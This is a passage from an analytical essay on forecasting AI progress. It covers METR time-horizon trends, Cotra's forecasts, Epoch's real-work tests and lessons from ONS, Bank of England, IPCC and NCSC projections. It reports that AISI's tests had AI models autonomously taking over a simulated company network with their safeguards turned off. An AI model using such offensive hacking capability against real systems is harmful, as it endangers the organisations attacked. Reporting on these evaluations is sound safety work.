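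METR also changed its tasks in its January revision, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, to about 3.5 hours, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11% (METR, 2026). The official starting point comes from the old tasks and the 2026 measurements come from the new ones, so part of the apparent progress is due to the change in tasks.

With both corrections, the seven-month trend gives 6.4 hours for early February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and 7.8 hours for early April, when it announced Mythos Preview. METR's central estimates are still about twice as high, but the interval for Opus 4.6 includes 6.4 hours, and the interval for Mythos Preview starts just above 7.8. On a logarithmic scale, the corrections remove more than half of the gap between the trend and the estimates. The evidence that progress was faster than the seven-month trend is good, but much weaker than the table suggests.

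The International Report projected that by 2027 AI would complete tasks of several hours with 80% success. Opus 4.5 had already reached a horizon of almost five hours at 50% success in November 2025, before the Report came out. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. If "several" means three hours, a model at the projected level would therefore have a 50% horizon of 12 to 18 hours, which is about what METR measured for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. AI may therefore have reached the projected level on METR's tasks by the spring of 2026, more than a year before July 2027, when the trend in the table reaches three hours.

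That date is uncertain because the ratio comes from older models. Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks lower its 80% horizon. METR's corrections for errors in the human timings would also reduce the model's 50% horizon to between five and eight hours. If either problem is serious, AI reached the level later in 2026.

The measurements become unreliable at about this point. According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the official pace. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In August it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so the best model available may have been ahead of the best one measured. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended with Mythos Preview. METR's November update uses longer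 tasks, which makes it a better guide to current models but again changes the basis of measurement.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. That forecast allowed for some acceleration. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within weeks, and on March 5 Cotra wrote that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

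METR's estimate of 12 hours did not contradict Cotra's forecast for December, since it was still below her 20th percentile, but it raised the starting point. From 12 hours, even a doubling time of seven months gives 32 hours after ten months. Her new guess of more than 100 hours requires a doubling about every 3.3 months, which is slightly slower than the rate METR estimated for models since 2024.

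If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the seven-month trend would reach only 14 hours by the end of the year, and the January forecast would look too high. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and gave more weight to individual results, such as the 14 long software tasks that Opus 4.6 could solve at least some of the time, though it solved only four of them reliably.

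METR's original tasks can't show whether Cotra was right to revise her forecast. The interval for Mythos Preview contains her entire range of 15 to 40 hours, and the tasks can't distinguish a model at 40 hours from one at 100. Cotra had warned that her colleagues might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year. An estimate of 24 hours looks low given the general ability of newer models, but that is a judgment rather than a measurement. A single forecast is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the outcome should fall outside the 20th to 80th percentile range two times in five.

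### Results from hacking tests

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also far exceeded the trends that AISI had fitted to its hacking tests.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had completed AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

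AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and AISI had not planted a way in.

This is strong evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't measure how fast. It gives no task length to add to AISI's trend, and a moderate gain in ability can move the success rate on a single hard test from close to zero to close to 100%.

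### Faster progress, or a weaker link to real work

AI progress may have sped up, which would explain these results. The neglected caveat would then be that trends can accelerate. The International Report's projection would not be wrong, because it applied only if the doubling time stayed at seven months, and it did not. But an official who treated the projection as a forecast would have prepared too late.

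Nguyen and Fithian's analysis strengthens this explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year. Most of that growth falls between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If gains in that range came easily, a projection based on them should have been too optimistic about longer tasks, but it was too pessimistic on METR's tasks.

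There is also evidence of a cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, based on METR's finding that the company's progress roughly doubled in speed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain significantly uncertain.

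Progress has been faster than the official trend but slower than at least one forecast of acceleration. Naam also tested *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which task lengths grow faster than exponentially. By his calculation, the scenario's horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, while horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long. *AI 2027* therefore overshot even the benchmark-based horizons by a factor of about three.

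The other explanation is that AI models improved faster on the tests than at real work. The neglected caveat would then be the one about what a time horizon means. OpenAI's internal task data support this explanation, as do Epoch AI's tests on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models by the standards they apply to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

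Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why high benchmark scores might not carry over. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The 65% is a share of points on a grading scheme, so it can't be converted into a time horizon or a success rate.

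Both explanations can be true. The International Report's projection concerned well-specified software tasks, and for those, the evidence favors faster progress. An official planning for changes in employment needs to know about ordinary work, where the same horizons would have overstated what AI could do. The evidence for a gap between test results and real work is strong, but the evidence that the gap is growing is weaker because it comes mostly from a few months of one company's records. METR's tests already overstated performance on real work in 2025, so a gap in 2026 does not show that performance on real work improved slowly.

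To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the gap over time. Let r be the time horizon on tests divided by the time horizon on real work, at the same success rate. If r stays constant, both horizons double at the same pace, and real work simply lags behind by

lag = D × log2(r)

With Naam's factor of 33, the lag is almost three years if the doubling time D is seven months, and about 20 months if D is four months. If r keeps rising, so does the lag, and the test trend becomes a steadily worse guide to real work.

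Measuring r requires a fixed set of real tasks, the same grading standard and several generations of models. Company records don't provide a fixed set of tasks when employees change what they delegate. Epoch AI's tasks could meet these requirements if it keeps running them on new models, but two rounds a month apart are too few to show a trend.

Experiments with people would also help, because most current work combines human and AI effort. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

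This design prevents people from choosing tasks that suit a new model, but the pilot covered only one task, with a result that a computer can time. The speedup also can't be compared directly with the roughly twelvefold speedup Anthropic staff informally report, because METR compared two AI models, with no group working without AI. Repeating the experiment on tasks that depend on judgment would be more informative. If each new model sped up that work about as much as it sped up programming, the gap would look like a delay. If the gains stayed small while test horizons kept doubling, the weaker link to real work would better explain the gap.

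Anthropic could provide another check by publishing success rates for its internal work. It appears to have the fastest-improving models, and Naam has called on it to release data comparable to OpenAI's.

### Why these results can't validate a projection to 2030

At one doubling every seven months, there are 8.6 doublings between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. One year of results covers only 1.7 of them, and two years cover 3.4. Curves that later diverge widely can agree closely over the first year or two. The three invented curves below all start at 2.5 hours with the same or nearly the same doubling time.

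| Growth | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every seven months | 8.2 hours | 27 hours | 950 hours |
| Levels off at 200 hours | 8.0 hours | 24 hours | 166 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 8.6 hours | 40 hours | about 900,000 hours |

The curves differ by less than 10% after one year, but after five they reach about a month of work, almost six months and more than 400 working years. METR's March note on modeling assumptions (2026) describes confidence intervals that often extend by a factor of two in both directions, far too wide to distinguish 8.0 hours from 8.6.

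Such errors also make the growth rate uncertain. Suppose someone measures one model at the start of a year and another at the end, each with an error of up to a factor of two in either direction. The expected 1.7 doublings could then appear as anything from a slight decline to 3.7 doublings. METR's trend is more reliable than this because it uses more models, and their measurements share some errors, but a few new points on the chart can still mislead.

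In August 2025, one reader of tdo's post considered GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year. The reader was right that no model would come close to four hours in 2025. But within four months, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's on METR's original tasks, though only about one and a half times as long on the revised tasks. Even with hindsight, how sharply progress sped up that autumn depends on which set of tasks is used.

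Task length in hours may also mean something different by 2030. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour programming task among several workers, but they can often divide a month-long project. If AI agents learn to do the same, a model that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need instead of one person, and a trend in team time could not simply continue the present trend.

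The conditions on which the 2030 projection depends will also be hardest to meet toward the end of the decade. Under the OpenAI spending plans that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute growth slows only after about 2028. Two good years of results before then would show what AI developers can do while compute is growing quickly, but not how far the trend would continue after that growth slowed.

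## Ways to state an extrapolation with its conditions attached

Statisticians, central bankers and climate scientists were publishing conditional projections long before anyone measured an AI model's time horizon. Some of their methods keep the condition visible to the reader, though they don't make the future easier to predict.

### Population projections

In April 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) projected a UK population of 71.0 million by mid-2034. Its overview states that the projections "are not forecasts" and don't predict changes in migration. It then lists recommended uses, such as estimating the future cost of state pensions, and uses to avoid, such as predicting a specific outcome.

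The ONS also names its most important assumption, and this helps readers more than the disclaimer does. Net migration is the only source of growth in these projections, and the ONS assumes it will average 230,000 people a year in the long run, down from 340,000 in the previous edition. The projected population for 2049 fell from 75.9 million to 72.4 million, and the lower migration figure directly accounts for roughly 2.5 million of that difference. Readers who disagree with 230,000 know which number to change, and they can look at 13 variants, including ones with high, low and zero net migration.

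The ONS got the 230,000 figure by averaging ten years of data, leaving out 2022, 2023 and 2024 because short-term factors pushed migration unusually high in those years. It lists the years it used and gives its reason in the main text, so readers can judge the choice. Choosing whether to start an AI trend in 2019 or 2024 is the same kind of decision.

Publications outside the ONS often keep the caveat. In a story about an earlier edition, The Independent reported that all the figures were "projections, not predictions or forecasts". Another story in The Independent gave the high and low variants for 2047, 83.6 million and 68.6 million, beside the main projection of 76.6 million. The Government Actuary's Department repeated the caveat in its *2022-based population projections*. These are only three examples, but the wording probably helped, because the caveat is a few words long and the ONS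 repeats it in nearly the same form every time, even in a blog post for the general public, Robards (2024), *Understanding our future population*.

The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, calls the line between projections and forecasts "a distinction without difference", partly because of the words' origins. A better argument for its view is that the ONS recommends its projections for planning health services and schools, and a planner who builds schools for the projected number of children is using the projection as a forecast. The disclaimer won't prevent empty classrooms if migration changes, but the planner knows from it to watch migration.

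A body could also use "not a forecast" to avoid being held to its numbers. The ONS warns that its projections "will inevitably differ" from the actual population, but its statisticians still compare old projections with later estimates. AISI also warns that its trend in hacking tasks is not a prediction, and it could publish the same kind of comparison.

### Interest rates and inflation

The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) puts its main condition in chart titles. One title begins "Conditioned on the market curve for interest rates" and then describes where inflation is heading. The market curve is the path of interest rates implied by prices in financial markets. Anyone who copies the chart with its title also copies the condition. The title of a chart of AI time horizons could likewise begin "If the doubling time stays at seven months".

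A table lists the other assumptions, such as energy prices that follow the futures markets. This makes revisions easy to understand. In July, the Bank projected inflation of 2.1% for the end of 2027. In November, it projected 4.0%, largely because energy prices had risen, with gas futures about 65% higher on average. The Bank also gives two scenarios for the end of 2027, with inflation at 5.5% if energy prices jump again and 3.6% if demand weakens. In April, when the Iran war had made energy prices especially uncertain, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, as Reuters (2026) reported.

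The Bank shows the uncertainty around its central projection as a fan that widens with time. It sets the width from its own forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, so that the outcome should fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100. Nobody can do this for time horizons yet, because METR introduced the measure only in 2025. But an institute that recorded its projections and how far each one missed could start to build a fan within a few years.

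Even the Bank leaves the condition out of its summary. The opening page states that inflation will rise to around 5% and "is then projected to fall", partly because of restrictive monetary policy, but it doesn't mention the market curve. On that curve, the Bank's interest rate rises from 4% to 4.9% by the end of 2027. Someone who reads only the summary won't learn that the projected fall in inflation assumes this increase.

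### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has tried since its third assessment in 2001 to standardize how its reports express uncertainty. "Likely," for example, means a probability of at least 66%. But the IPCC doesn't apply this language to the emissions scenarios used in climate models. It describes the results as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and takes no position on the assumptions behind them. Readers therefore learn how much warming to expect if emissions follow a given path, but not how probable that path is.

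The climate scenario RCP8.5 came without a probability, and many people assumed a wrong one. Researchers developed it in 2011 as one of four paths for climate models. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no new climate policy, so it was a high case even for a world that did nothabout climate change. Yet, as Scientific American noted in 2020, climate studies often called it the "business-as-usual" trajectory, which made it sound like the path the world was already on.

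Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The mistake also had some basis in a real trend. Emissions had grown 30% in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared, and continued growth in coal, oil and gas did not seem far-fetched. But the rapid growth in coal use during the 2000s was a poor guide to the longer term.

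In a 2020 *Nature* comment, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Some climate scientists thought the label "business as usual" was a minor matter. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt accepted dropping it but called the change "just not very substantive".

The label mattered more in 2026, when the researchers who design scenarios for the next IPCC assessment judged emissions as high as RCP8.5's "implausible", given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump then posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Eos recounts in *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. RCP8.5 had never been a prediction, but years of being called "business as usual" had made it look like one. Trump might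 have attacked climate science anyway, so the episode doesn't show how much the label damaged climate science's credibility.

The label's effect on estimates of progress is easier to measure. Expected warming by 2100 is now about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7°C of that difference to policy and technology. The rest comes from using a scenario that was never likely as the baseline.

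Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the seven new scenarios have plainer names, from "low-to-negative" to "high". The "medium" scenario assumes that climate policy stays as it was in 2025, and leads to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. Its designers warn that it is not a "most likely" scenario, and they assign no probabilities to any of the seven. Readers may still take it as the most likely one, because "medium" sounds like a best guess and many people use "business as usual" to mean that current policies continue. The OECD's AI scenario called "progress continues" is open to the same misreading.

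### Probability words in a British threat assessment

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2025, attaches probabilities to its judgments using the British intelligence community's standard scale. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

One judgment combines a probability with a condition: if defenses lag or don't change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The summary and the body use identical wording, so people who read only the summary still see the probability and the condition. Another sentence, "Technical surprise is likely," covers the risk that the trend will break.

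One weakness of this format is that the percentages are in an image, so they can be lost when the text is copied or extracted. The NCSC also doesn't use its scale consistently. It judges fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, but its next sentence says without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Quoting only that sentence makes something with a chance of about 30% seem impossible.

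AI models completed AISI's simulated network attacks in spring 2026, but AISI had given them initial access, so these were not end-to-end attacks. If a fully automated advanced attack does happen by 2027, that alone won't show that the NCSC's judgment was poor, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. With enough judgments on the same scale, someone could check whether they happen that often, which nobody could do for a statement like "The trajectory is clear".

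### What readers notice

Writers who leave out uncertainty often do so because they fear that readers will lose trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do lose trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and some saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated the number and the people who wrote the report.

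| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it or its source, while the vague sentence reduced trust in both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, the range did slightly reduce trust in the number, but the vague sentence reduced it more than three times as much.

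In the later experiments, readers treated a number qualified by "estimated" or "around" almost as if it stood alone. One trade publication's version of the April letter, "roughly every four months", therefore probably does little to convey uncertainty. Doubling or halving a range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed to readers.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the figure of 3.9% thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a later survey experiment with 10,519 people. It found that a range around COVID-19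 statistics may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in the source.

Probability words on their own are less reliable. Van der Bles and colleagues review research which found that people differ considerably in what they take words such as "likely" to mean. The NCSC's scale helps only readers who look at it.

All these experiments concerned present or past facts. None tested "if this trend continues" or measured whether people acted differently. They are good evidence that an official can include a numerical range without losing the public's trust, but weaker evidence about conditions. The sentence that reduced trust was vague, and a specific condition might do better, but the experiments can't confirm that.

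### The case for blunt warnings

A letter to business leaders is meant to make them act, and they have much else to read. AISI's full interpretation of one result for one model takes 42 words and includes a token limit, and few chief executives would finish a letter written that way.

Nor do they need precision to make the right decision. A precaution is worth taking if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it prevents an attack, L is the damage the attack would do and c is the cost of the precaution. The precautions that Kendall and Jarvis recommend are cheap for most businesses, so the inequality holds at any plausible doubling time. A letter that gets more companies to back up their data may do more good than an exact one that they ignore.

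This argument strongly supports keeping the letter short, but it does little to justify an inaccurate number. If the decision doesn't depend on the doubling time, the ministers could have left it out or given it correctly without weakening their advice.

Another defense of bluntness is that the direction and speed of progress matter more than the exact level. Foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises them to "watch the slope of the curve more than our current point on it". On this view, it matters little whether the best model's time horizon is 12 hours or 16. The example holds up because the gap is less than half a doubling, or about three months if the time horizon doubles every seven months. But the doubling time is the slope, so anyone who thinks the slope matters most has even more reason to want an accurate doubling time and to know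 what it measures.

Larger errors in the level also change the projected date. Foxphilip's explainer says that if the trend continues, AI will complete week-long tasks in 2028. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every seven months, the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in early 2027 and 168 hours in the spring of 2028. The 2028 date therefore apparently assumes a week counted around the clock. METR calls 167 hours a month of work. The slope and the condition are clear in the explainer, but the definition of a week moves the date by more than a year.

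The main argument against bluntness is that the trend may change. If the doubling time returns to eight months, a skeptic could quote "doubling every 4 months" and "The trajectory is clear" as a failed prediction, and business leaders might take the next warning less seriously. If progress speeds up instead, companies that planned around a four-month doubling time will be late, and the letter gave them no reason to expect faster progress. Critics did use this kind of opening in the RCP8.5 episode, although we can't infer from it how much trust is at stake.

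### Rewriting the ministers' sentence

This reply works only if a condition can fit into a warning that people will still read. The April letter is a fair test. The sentence with the doubling time has 18 words, and the one that begins "The trajectory is clear" has 31. The following replacement for both is the author's own wording, not that of AISI or the government:

> In AISI's tests, the length of hacking tasks that AI completed with 80% success doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. If that pace continues, in a year AI will manage tasks about six times as long. The pace could also speed up or slow down, which is a reason to prepare now.

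This version is 50 words, one more than the original, and restores the field, the success rate, the period and the past tense. The first sentence will stay true whatever happens to the trend. The second is a projection with its condition attached, and the third covers a break from the trend in either direction. AISI had made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February, so the ministers could have written this in April. If they had a newer estimate of four months, they could have used it with its own dates.

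The rewrite still doesn't explain that "length" means the time a human expert would need, and some readers will think it means how long the AI works. It also omits the token limit and doesn't say that the tests don't show how AI would do against defended systems. A link to AISI's method could have supplied all three, if AISI had published its method by then. The rewrite also drops the comparison with the earlier eight-month estimate, which removes some of the urgency.

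An experiment like the one on the BBC website could test whether business leaders would respond as strongly to the new version. The government could send each version to half of a random sample of companies, ask the recipients what they think has doubled, and count how many sign up for the NCSC's warning service.
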